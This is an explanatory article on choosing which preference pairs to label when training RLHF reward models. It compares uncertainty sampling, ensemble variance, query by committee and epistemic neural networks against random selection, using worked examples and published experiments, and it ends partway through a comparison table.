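# Choosing which language-model preference pairs to label: acquisition functions and the label savings measured for them

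## Preference pairs, human labels and what it means to save them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to what people want from it. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

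Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that labelling 100,000 preference pairs would take more than four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes each. Some of that work is probably wasted, because many pairs do little to improve the reward model. An acquisition function scores unlabelled pairs so that people label only the most useful ones. The score may be based on the variance across several reward models, information gain, double Thompson sampling, optimal experimental design or the expected gap in quality between the responses. It isn't settled whether this beats picking pairs at random. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection, while Gleave and Irving, using the same human comparisons, found no significant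 gain.

### From a choice to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, and a labeller chooses the better response. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many language models. Two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma, and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa.

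To get from such choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given the prompt x, depend only on the difference between their rewards r:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities. As Liu and colleagues point out, we can therefore learn only the differences between rewards from comparisons, not their absolute level.

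Fitting the reward model means finding the parameters θ that make the observed choices most probable. Given n labelled pairs, with y⁺ the preferred response in each and y⁻ the other, this amounts to minimising the loss

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻))

where the sum runs over the n pairs. Suppose the model gave one response a probability of 0.73 before the labeller chose. If the labeller picks that response, the label adds 0.31 to the sum; if the labeller picks the other one, it adds 1.31. The pull that a label exerts on the predicted difference equals one minus the probability that the model had given to the chosen response. A choice that the model already predicted with 99% confidence therefore hardly changes it, which is the simplest reason to expect some labels to be worth more than others.

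When an acquisition function selects the pairs to label, the reward model is trained in repeated rounds. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes one version of this process. Each round starts with a batch of prompts, and language models write several responses to each. The current reward model predicts a reward for every response, along with a margin of uncertainty. The acquisition function picks two responses per prompt, and a labeller (in their experiments a large language model) compares them. The experimenters then update the reward model on all the labels collected so far and move on to the next batch. The quality of each round's selection therefore depends on a reward model trained only on labels from earlier rounds, and at the start there are almost no labels to train it on.

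### What there is to choose from

Experimenters run this loop in two settings. In pool-based selection, they start with a fixed collection of pairs and reveal a pair's label only when the acquisition function picks it. Gleave and Irving used a training pool of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, as did Melo and colleagues. Melo and colleagues scored the whole pool in every round and moved a batch of high-scoring pairs into the training set. Gleave and Irving drew 16 pairs at random, labelled the one with the highest score, and repeated this until they had 4,096 labels. Random selection in this setting means drawing pairs from the pool without scoring them.

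The alternative is for the acquisition function to pick two responses from a candidate set, meaning those generated for one prompt. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) had a small language model write 100 responses to each prompt, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. Because the acquisition function doesn't choose the prompt, every prompt uses one label, even if none of its pairs is worth labelling, whereas selection from a pool can skip a prompt.

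The meaning of "random" also varies slightly between candidate-set experiments. Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled two distinct responses from the language model, which they call passive exploration. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, randomly picked two of sixteen samples from a single model. Melikidze and colleagues randomly picked two from the responses of 30 different models. Responses from different models are likely to differ more than two samples from the same one, so a random pair in that experiment may carry more information than a random pair in the others.

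Each setting has a weakness as a test. People have compared every pair in a pool, so an experimenter can use real human labels, which is the reason Melo and colleagues give for using one. Nobody has compared all 4,950 pairs for each of thousands of prompts, so Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues used a simulated labeller, a model that supplies the labels in place of people. However, Gleave and Irving warn that a pool may understate the benefit of selection, since newly generated pairs could be more informative than any in the pool.

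### Reading a saving off two learning curves

An experiment yields a learning curve for each method of selection: performance, for instance the reward model's accuracy on choices it has not seen, plotted against the number of labels. One can compare two curves vertically and ask how much better one method does after the same number of labels. A label saving is a horizontal comparison. It fixes a level of performance and looks up how many labels each method needed to get there:

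label saving = 1 − (labels the method needs) / (labels the comparator needs)

Some researchers instead divide the number of labels random selection needs by the number their method needs. *STREAMLINE* (2023), a paper on active learning for images, calls this ratio labelling efficiency. If random selection needs 200 labels and the method needs 100, the efficiency is 2× and the saving is 50%. The same improvement can look quite different on the two scales, since doubling the efficiency from 10× to 20× raises the saving only from 90% to 95%.

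The measured label saving depends on the performance level at which methods are compared. On a set of wildlife photographs, the *STREAMLINE* method led at lower accuracies and then temporarily fell behind its competitors. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore plot the number of queries one method needs against the number another needs over a range of performance levels. With a fixed pool, the saving also falls to zero if labelling continues until the pool is empty, because every method then has the same labels.

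The label saving depends at least as much on the comparator. With fewer than 20,000 labels, Asghari and colleagues matched the performance that offline RLHF, a standard procedure, reached with 200,000, a saving of more than 90%. Offline RLHF collects all its labels on responses from the original language model before training it. Their method updated the model after every batch, so later labels concerned better responses. The 90% therefore combines the effects of choosing pairs and continual updating. Their run with continual updating and randomly chosen pairs, which they also plotted, is the closer comparator for selection alone.

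### Two sources of uncertainty

People often disagree about which response is better. Melo and colleagues put agreement between labellers on this kind of data at 60% to 75%, while random choices would agree half the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT model, reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that browses the web, agreement was 73%.

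People don't always agree with themselves either. In the experiment behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that differences in taste between labellers explain only part of the noise.

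An average agreement rate doesn't show how the noise is spread over the pairs. Two independent labellers agree on a pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the chance that a labeller picks a given one of the two responses. If p were the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 73% would imply that about 84% of people favour the more popular response. But the rate would also be 73% if people were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. More than half of a random sample would then be pairs whose next label is equally likely to favour either response, however many labels have already been collected.

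This randomness in the labels is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels can reduce it. Asking several people about the same pair gives a steadier answer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common answer of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But this triples the number of labels, and the researchers usually collected only one per comparison.

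The same prediction can come with different amounts of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, propose measuring the two separately, based on how strongly the hypotheses that still fit the data can favour each of two answers. If a group of similar cases has one label for each answer, the best estimate is 0.5, and their formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.62 and an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.38. With ten labels for each answer, the estimate is still 0.5, but epistemic uncertainty, the part that further labels could reduce, falls to 0.33, and aleatoric uncertainty rises to 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a learner should request labels where epistemic uncertainty is high. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likewise describe reducing epistemic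 uncertainty quickly as the main idea of active learning.

### Where uncertainty sampling goes wrong

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair whose predicted probability is nearest one half. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists it among the common ways of choosing pairs for reward models. Its several formulas, including the entropy of the prediction and the margin between the two probabilities, all rank the pairs in the same order when there are only two answers. None of them separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

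A small example makes the problem visible. Take an ensemble, that is, several reward models fitted to the same task, each of which is called a member. Four members give these rewards to six responses, A to F, to one prompt:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −4 | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 | −4 | −1 |
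| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The members' differences are 1, −1, 1 and −1 for A–B; 3, −3, 3 and −3 for C–D; and all zero for E–F. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each difference into that member's probability that the first response of the pair wins.

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| C–D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
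| E–F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks A–C low because all four members predict that A beats C, with a mean probability of 0.99. It ranks A–B, C–D and E–F joint first, although the members disagree only on the first two. On A–B and C–D, members 1 and 3 predict one winner and members 2 and 4 the other, so a label would be evidence against half the ensemble. On E–F, every member gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so either label would fit all four equally well.

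Pairs like E–F occur in practice whenever two responses mean the same thing. Asghari and colleagues show one from their experiments, in which the prompt asked whether a comment was negative or positive and the two responses were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A labeller can pick one, but the choice provides almost no information about what people want from an answer.

Uncertainty sampling did not significantly outperform random selection on the Reddit summaries. Gleave and Irving suspect that this confusion was the cause, because aleatoric uncertainty in their data varied widely from pair to pair and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty. A reward model's probability is also an imperfect guide to human disagreement. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that reward models predicted similar reward differences whether annotators were divided or largely agreed,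 even after training on every annotator's label. A disputed pair can therefore have a prediction far from one half. A prediction of exactly one half doesn't show that a pair is disputed either, since a few more labels may settle it. To tell A–B and C–D from E–F, an acquisition function has to use the members' separate predictions, which are lost in the average.

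## Ensemble variance and its first test on a language model

The simplest way to use the members' separate predictions is to measure how far apart they lie. If p_k is the probability that member k of an ensemble of K gives to the first response winning, the ensemble variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from their mean p̄:

V = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

A labeller judges the pair with the largest V. V is zero when all members give the same probability, whatever that probability is. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the members are certain that one response will win and the other half are certain of the opposite.

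In the example with responses A to F, the members' probabilities for A–B are 0.73 and 0.27. Both lie 0.23 from the mean of 0.5, so V is 0.053. For C–D, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. Both lie 0.45 from the mean, so V is 0.205. For E–F, V is zero. Ensemble variance therefore picks C–D, whereas uncertainty sampling ranks the three pairs equally.

Some algebra makes the relation between the two rules exact. A label that favours the first response with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), and for any ensemble

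p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/K) Σ p_k(1 − p_k) + V

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. It is largest at p̄ = 0.5, so ranking pairs by it is the same as uncertainty sampling. The sum on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the label, from the members' individual predictions. The remaining term, V, estimates epistemic uncertainty.

| Pair | Total | Randomness the members expect | Ensemble variance |
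|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.053 |
| C–D | 0.25 | 0.045 | 0.205 |
| E–F | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0 |

BALD splits the prediction's entropy, instead of its variance, in the same way. Kaufmann and colleagues note that several researchers have selected pairs by just one part of it, the average entropy of the members' predictions, which corresponds to the middle column. That rule would put E–F first, and it favours the comparisons people find hardest.

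The variance can also be taken over the predicted reward differences instead of the probabilities, as in the algorithm in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026). The variance of the differences can be large even when the variance of the probabilities is small. If half the members predict a difference of 6 and the other half a difference of 10, the variance of the differences is 4, compared with 1 for A–B. But all the members give the first response a probability above 0.997, so the variance of the probabilities is almost zero and a label would probably teach them little about which response wins.

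Neither version accounts for response quality. Every member ranks C and D below the other four responses, so labeling the pair that ensemble variance selects would settle which of the two worst answers is worse. That is useful for a reward model that has to be accurate everywhere, but less useful for finding only the best answer.

Despite this, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes ensemble disagreement as the most common uncertainty-based acquisition function. One reason is that training several networks is easier than computing a full probability distribution over the parameters of one large network. However, V measures disagreement only among the trained members, so it is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty only if those members represent the range of reward models that would fit the labels.

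### Query by committee

Researchers were requesting labels where models disagree before language models existed. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky trained a committee of simple classifiers on the same examples, then requested the label of an input that half the members classified as positive and half as negative. If all the classifiers that fit the labels collected so far split evenly on an input, either answer rules out half of them. This provides one bit of information, the most a binary label can provide. Finding the inputs that split all these classifiers evenly is usually impractical, so the committee serves as a sample of them.

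Their simplest example is a game of guessing a hidden number between 0 and 1, where the player learns after each guess whether it was too high or too low. Guessing the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it every time, so ten guesses leave an interval of about 0.001. Random guesses increasingly fall outside the remaining interval, where the answer is already certain, so ten of them leave an interval of about 0.17 on average. The error falls exponentially with the number of well-chosen guesses, but only as an inverse power of the number of random ones.

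Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for the perceptron, a neural network with a single layer, but a committee of two had almost the same error as random selection until there were more than a few examples per weight. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed more generally that the error of a two-member committee falls exponentially if the information gained per query stays above some positive minimum.

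These results are the classical reason to expect large savings from disagreement, but they rest on assumptions that human preferences don't meet. In the models that Seung and colleagues analysed, labels contain no noise and at least one of the classifiers considered is right about every input. Disagreement can then come only from a lack of data, and one label eliminates every classifier that predicted the opposite. Human labels are noisy, so one label only makes some reward models less plausible than others.

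The original rule also counts votes and ignores how confident they are. In the running example, the members split two against two on both A–B and C–D, so vote counting ranks the two pairs equally. Ensemble variance favours C–D because the members disagree more strongly there. Vote counting is still used, however. Singhal and colleagues have each member vote for the response it ranks highest among 20, and send a prompt to the labeller only when the votes are scattered enough.

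### Mixed results on robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the variance rule to reward models built from deep neural networks. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. A labeller watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. The ensemble had three members, each trained on its own random resample of the labels. The experimenters drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed the labeller those with the highest variance across the members' predictions.

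To test whether the selection helped, they repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs. In these runs a program supplied the labels, always preferring the clip with the higher true reward. Each robotics run used 700 labels and each Atari run 5,500. The curves average five runs per robotics task and three per game. This setting favoured ensemble variance because the labels had almost none of the noise found in human choices.

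The results varied by task. Christiano and colleagues published them as training curves, one panel per task, and did not report how many labels the variance rule saved. They called the rule a "crude approximation" and wrote that in some tasks it "actually impairs performance". They would have preferred to choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, but left that to future work.

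Later researchers have summarised the same comparison differently. Gleave and Irving count an improvement on around three quarters of the tasks, which would be about eleven of the fifteen. Clarke's Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), describes an improvement on some tasks and either no significant difference or worse performance on others. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, Ibarz, Leike, Irving and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random. They explained that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates had not improved on random choice and had slowed down the updates of the reward model.

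The result on any single task is weak evidence, because the curves plot the trained agent's performance, which depends on chance in reinforcement learning as well as on the quality of the reward model. In an early experiment on CartPole, the simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Clarke needed 40 runs to reduce the error to an acceptable level. The 2017 experiment used three to five runs, so some of its apparent gains and losses may be due to chance.

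Clarke then tried to find out why selection works on some tasks but not others. On CartPole, none of four acquisition functions needed significantly fewer labels than random selection. One of the four was the standard deviation across ensemble members, which ranks pairs in the same order as the variance. On a small grid where the agent had to reach a goal next to a patch of lava, selection by disagreement beat random selection, though this result is based on only three random seeds.

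Useful comparisons were rarer on the grid than on CartPole. About 95% of the grid clips from an agent moving at random contained neither the goal nor the lava, so most random pairs would have shown two clips of equal value. CartPole could be learned from around 30 labels, which Clarke suspects are too few for the ensemble's uncertainty estimates to become reliable.

### The first test on a language model

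Gleave and Irving knew of no earlier attempt to choose preference pairs actively while fine-tuning a language model. A reward model that starts from a pretrained language model already needs fewer labels, because it doesn't have to learn language from them. Gleave and Irving hoped active selection would reduce the number further.

They built each member from the same pretrained model, a small, 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher. They replaced its final layer with a new one that outputs a reward, then fine-tuned the entire network on the preference labels. Each member's new layer started from different random values. For each member, they also randomly gave every label a weight of 0 or 2, with equal probability, and kept these label weights fixed throughout training. Each member therefore learned from about half of the labels, with each one counted twice, and any two members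 had about a quarter of all the labels in common.

The labels came from the Reddit summaries, and the algorithm selected one of every 16 pairs it drew for labeling. Christiano and colleagues selected one in ten, which is somewhat less strict, so a worse result is unlikely to be due to a lack of candidates.

Gleave and Irving compared random selection, uncertainty sampling, ensemble variance and a form of Thompson sampling. Their Thompson rule drew one ensemble member at random and picked the data point to which that member gave the highest reward. Double Thompson sampling instead draws two members and compares the response each ranks first for a prompt, so the members' disagreement determines which responses are compared. Gleave and Irving's rule used a single member to choose from ready-made pairs, so it did not favour pairs on which members disagreed. Its result is therefore little evidence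 about double Thompson sampling.

None of the three rules did significantly better than random selection, as measured by the reward models' accuracy on unseen human choices over five random seeds. This held with both 1,024 and 4,096 labels, and also when the test summaries were of news articles instead of Reddit posts.

However, this experiment is stronger evidence against a large saving than against a moderate one, which it could easily have missed. When Gleave and Irving trained the 417-million-parameter model on all the human comparisons, it matched the labellers' choices on 61.8% of the Reddit test pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 points on either side. Guessing gives 50%, so accuracy can't have risen by more than about 12 points between 4,096 labels and the full 92,858. That increase is about four and a half doublings, so each doubling added at most 2.6 points on average. If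 accuracy rose at about that rate near 4,096 labels, a rule that halved the labels needed would have beaten random selection by less than 3 points. With intervals as wide as the one for the full dataset, five seeds might not have shown such a difference to be significant.

### Checking the variance against known probabilities

Ensemble variance may have failed to beat random selection because it measures epistemic uncertainty poorly, or because epistemic uncertainty, even when measured well, doesn't predict which labels will help. The pairs might also all be about equally informative, in which case no acquisition function could do much better than random selection.

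These possibilities are hard to tell apart using human labels, because nobody knows the true probability behind a single human choice. Gleave and Irving therefore made a dataset with known probabilities. They trained a reward model, which they call the oracle, on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They drew each pair's label at random according to the oracle's probability for that pair, then trained ensembles on part of this data.

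The error on a pair is now the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's predicted probability and the oracle's, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. If both give a pair a probability of 0.5, the error is zero, even though the label is equally likely to go either way. A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty should be low on such a pair and high on pairs where the ensemble's prediction is far from the oracle's.

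Ensemble variance correlated only weakly with the error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and rose with more members, to a high of 0.36 with 42. It was also slightly higher with larger language models and with the random weights of 0 and 2, though the difference for the weights was not statistically significant.

The problem was specific to the spread between ensemble members, and the averaged predictions were much better. In tests on the human data, when the reward models gave their favoured summary a probability of 70%, people chose it roughly 70% of the time. An ensemble can accurately estimate how often it errs overall and still give little indication of which pairs it gets wrong.

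Gleave and Irving conclude that active selection failed largely because the uncertainty estimates were poor. The correlation of 0.36 supports this, but less strongly than it appears to, because even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not correlate perfectly with the error. Such an estimate gives the expected error, and the actual error on a pair can be small by chance. The 0.36 should therefore be compared with the maximum achievable correlation, which is unknown but below 1.

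Even a weak correlation can help in choosing the best of 16. If the score and the error (on a suitable scale) roughly follow a joint normal distribution, selecting by a perfect score would give pairs whose error is 1.8 standard deviations above the average. A rank correlation of 0.36 would give about 0.7, and 0.25 would give about 0.5. Selection with either correlation would find errors much less well than a perfect score would, but clearly better than random selection. If it still didn't improve accuracy, poor estimates were probably not the only reason.

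### Members that resemble one another

Gleave and Irving favour the explanation that the ensemble members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained network, and fine-tuning on a few thousand labels may not have moved them far from it. Suppose the pretrained network's representation of two summaries doesn't capture a factual error in one of them. Every member might then give that summary a 90% chance of winning, when most people would reject it. The variance would be close to zero despite the large error, so the acquisition function would skip a pair whose label could help correct the ensemble.

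They see this as a trade-off. A reward model has to stay close to the pretrained model to learn from few labels, but the closer the ensemble members stay to it, the less they differ from one another. This is less of a problem for networks trained from scratch. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that different random starting values were enough to produce a diverse set of reward functions on control tasks. The robotics reward models of Christiano and colleagues, which were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, also did not start from a shared pretrained model.

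This comparison fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because language and control tasks differ in many other ways. A direct test would compare an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model with one fine-tuned from several separately pretrained models. Gleave and Irving propose ensembles of the second kind as a remedy but did not train any. They suggest that several smaller pretrained models might work better than one large one.

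They also suggest using far more members, and extrapolate from the rise between 3 and 42 that thousands might give good enough estimates. This seems optimistic if the members are copies of one pretrained model. Part of the rise probably comes from measuring the same disagreement more precisely. If the members' predictions are roughly normally distributed, a variance computed from three of them has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With 42 members the standard error is 22% of the variance, so further members can add little precision. Adding members also cannot reveal an error that all of them share. Later researchers made large ensembles practical by training only small heads on a single language model, but the quality of the estimates depends on how different those heads can be made.

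The acquisition rule could also be at fault. Correcting a large error on one pair may not improve the reward model's predictions on others. For example, a summary may be so odd that its label doesn't help the model judge other summaries. The oracle experiment measured how well the variance identifies errors, not how much labeling those pairs improves accuracy. Gleave and Irving consider it unlikely that the rule alone explains their result, because it had worked for Christiano and colleagues. That argument depends on the earlier success, which was uneven, and Ibarz and colleagues did not see an improvement.

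The remaining possibility is that the pairs were all about equally informative. Clarke's master's thesis offers some support for this. In one experiment, random selection and BALD performed similarly on a set of 50 candidate pairs from CartPole. When Clarke added 50 copies of one pair, random selection needed many more labels because about half of its choices were copies, while BALD did about as well as before. An acquisition function therefore helps mainly when there are many useless pairs to avoid.

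It isn't clear which of these situations the Reddit summaries resemble. They are all short texts of one kind, compared for the same purpose, and Gleave and Irving accept that random selection may be a strong baseline on such a narrow task. But the amount of noise varied widely from pair to pair, so a good rule should be able to avoid the noisier pairs. To find out, Gleave and Irving propose revealing all the labels, repeatedly adding whichever pair most improves accuracy on held-out data, and comparing the results with random selection. This would estimate the most labels that any acquisition function could have saved on these summaries.

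## Better uncertainty estimates from many small reward heads

Fine-tuning a separate copy of a language model for each member of an ensemble takes a lot of compute, and Gleave and Irving suspected that their copies were too similar to give useful uncertainty estimates. Later researchers instead ran one language model and trained many small heads on it. The language model turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called features, and each head is a small neural network that turns these features into a reward. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 heads to a model with nine billion parameters, which increased the parameter count by well under 5%, whereas 100 fine-tuned copies would have had 900 billion parameters in total.

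As with fine-tuned copies, no head can use information that the shared features miss. The heads can only represent uncertainty about how people weigh the features that the language model computes, and only if the heads stay different from one another.

### Keeping the heads different

Training on the same labels makes heads more alike, as does the usual penalty on large weights, which pulls every head towards zero. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead used a penalty that pulls each of their ten heads towards its own random starting weights.

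Suppose the features are two numbers, politeness and accuracy, and each head's reward is a weighted sum of them. If every labelled pair differs only in politeness, the labels give no information about the weight on accuracy. The usual penalty shrinks that weight to zero in every head, so accuracy doesn't affect any head's reward. The other penalty pulls each weight toward its starting value, so a head that started with an accuracy weight of 1 keeps it, and so does a head that started with −1. If two responses are equally polite but the first is two units more accurate, these heads give the first response probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 of being preferred, and the ensemble variance is 0.145. The predictions differ because labels are missing, which is what an estimate of epistemic uncertainty requires. Dwaracherla and colleagues weakened the penalty in inverse proportion to the number of labels,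 so the data gradually outweighed the starting values.

Another way is to give each ensemble member a prior network, which is a random network that training never changes. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proposed this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each member outputs the sum of its prior network and a trainable network. The trainable network learns to cancel the random contribution on inputs similar to the labelled ones but not elsewhere, so the members disagree on other inputs. For heads that are weighted sums, the two methods are equivalent because pulling the trainable weights towards zero pulls the total towards the fixed random weights.

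Both methods produce disagreement that doesn't depend on the labels. Resampling the data, as Gleave and Irving did with label weights of 0 and 2, can't do this on its own. If the first twenty labellers all choose the longer response, every resample contains the same preference, and every ensemble member will learn it.

*The Neural Testbed* (2021) reports that prior networks were crucial for improving on plain ensembles in a set of small artificial classification problems. But those prior networks came from the same random process that generated the problems. Nobody knows the equivalent process for human preferences, so prior networks may help less there.

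### A reward that depends on a random index

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) puts these methods into one general form. An epistemic neural network has an extra input z, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. A reward model of this kind outputs r(x, y, z). It is an ordinary reward model when z is held fixed, and the variation in reward as z changes represents epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of K heads is the special case in which z is a whole number from 1 to K that selects one head.

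The general form also covers networks that are not ensembles. One is the epinet, introduced by Osband and colleagues, a small network that takes a larger network's features and a list of random numbers as input. Each new list gives a different set of predictions from the same weights. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, a network with an epinet represented uncertainty better than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues used sets of heads in their preference experiments, so they did not test whether the epinet's advantage extends to preference data.

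### What a second label reveals

To illustrate the uncertainty they want to measure, Osband and colleagues use a drawing that a network classifies as a rabbit or a duck with equal probability. Either people are evenly split, or they all agree and the network lacks the data to predict their answer. The prediction for one person is 0.5 in both cases. The prediction for a pair differs, because two people will disagree half the time if people are evenly split and never if everyone agrees.

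A prediction for several labels at once is a joint prediction. With an ensemble, one computes it separately for each member and then averages. For two labellers judging the same preference pair, the probability that both choose the first response is

(1/K) Σ p_k² = p̄² + V

where V is the ensemble variance. Multiplying the two single predictions would give only p̄². The ensemble variance is therefore exactly the amount by which the first label changes the joint prediction. In the example with responses A to F:

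| Pair | First response wins | Both labellers choose it | It wins again after winning once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| C–D | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| E–F | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The same calculation works for labels on different pairs. If a labeller prefers A to B, the predicted probability that C beats D rises from 0.50 to 0.71, because the ensemble members that scored A above B also score C above D. Ensemble variance scores each pair separately, so it doesn't capture this effect.

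Researchers assess joint predictions with joint log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the whole set of observed labels. Suppose two labellers both choose C over D. The ensemble gave this outcome a probability of 0.455, so its joint log loss is 0.79. A single reward model that predicts 0.5 for each label gives the outcome a probability of 0.25, so its loss is 1.39. On either label alone, both models have the same loss, 0.69. But if people are split evenly between C and D, the ensemble has the higher joint loss on average, 1.94 compared with 1.39, because it gave a low probability to the labellers disagreeing. A model therefore can't improve its joint log loss just by expressing more epistemic uncertainty everywhere.

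Wen, Osband and colleagues argue in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) that many kinds of decisions require accurate joint predictions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) gives a simple example with 100 options, of which 99 pay off at random half the time and the last pays off either always or never. Every option has a 50% chance of paying off on the next try, so single predictions can't identify the one option worth testing. A joint prediction for two tries of the same option can, because the last option must give the same result twice. Osband and colleagues prove more generally that a model with a small loss on single predictions can lead to decisions no better than guessing, while a small joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

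Measuring joint loss on language data would take a great many randomly drawn preference pairs at once, because two such pairs are usually only weakly related and a label on one hardly changes the prediction for the other. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs at random and then builds a longer list by drawing repeatedly from those two. The repeated inputs make the dependence between labels detectable.

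Dwaracherla and colleagues used this measure to compare their ten-head reward model with a single head after 40,000 labels each. The losses on single predictions were similar, but the ten heads had a much lower joint loss. This is an easy test to pass, since a single head cannot represent dependence between labels, and Dwaracherla and colleagues call it a sanity check. They did not compare the heads with an ensemble of fine-tuned models, or check how well the variance identified the pairs with the largest errors, where Gleave and Irving had found only a weak correlation. Separate heads could plausibly give better estimates than fine-tuned copies, but this experiment doesn't establish that they do.

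### One hundred heads on Gemma

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used a larger ensemble and updated the language model as labels arrived. They started from Gemma 9B, a nine-billion-parameter language model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and kept another 2,000 for tuning and evaluation.

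Each round used 64 prompts. Gemma wrote 16 responses to each, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt. Each of the 100 heads, which included its own prior network, predicted the probability that one response would beat the other. For each prompt, the pair with the largest variance across the heads went to the simulated labeller. The experimenters then used the 64 labels to update a separate main head and the features beneath it. Next, they updated the trainable part of each of the 100 heads, leaving the features and prior networks unchanged. Finally, they trained Gemma on the main head's predictions alone, since the 100 heads served only to choose pairs.

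The simulated labeller was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. It chose between responses at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The same reward model judged the results. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 unseen prompts, that it prefers the trained model's response to the original model's. The experiment measures how quickly each method learns this labeller's preferences. Human choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry formula as closely, and no people checked whether the final responses were better.

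Asghari and colleagues give an example that helps explain what the variance rule does at the start. For the prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair "positive" and "Neutral." had the largest variance, while the two answers that both meant positive had the smallest. They computed these variances before collecting any labels, so all the disagreement came from random weights. Random heads give similar rewards to responses with similar features, so at first the rule mostly selects pairs of responses that differ from each other. A simpler rule that chose dissimilar responses without an ensemble might provide some of the same benefit, but they did not test one.

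### How much of the gain comes from selection

In the main result, training with fewer than 20,000 labels matched offline training on 200,000, but the two procedures differ in several ways. Asghari and colleagues also ran two intermediate versions.

| Method | Gemma's responses come from | Pair to label | Main reward head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | Two random samples | Linear |
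| Periodic | A model retrained every 25,600 labels | Two random samples | Linear |
| Online | A model updated every 64 labels | Random two of 16 | Linear |
| Online with variance rule | A model updated every 64 labels | Largest ensemble variance among 120 pairs | Two hidden layers |

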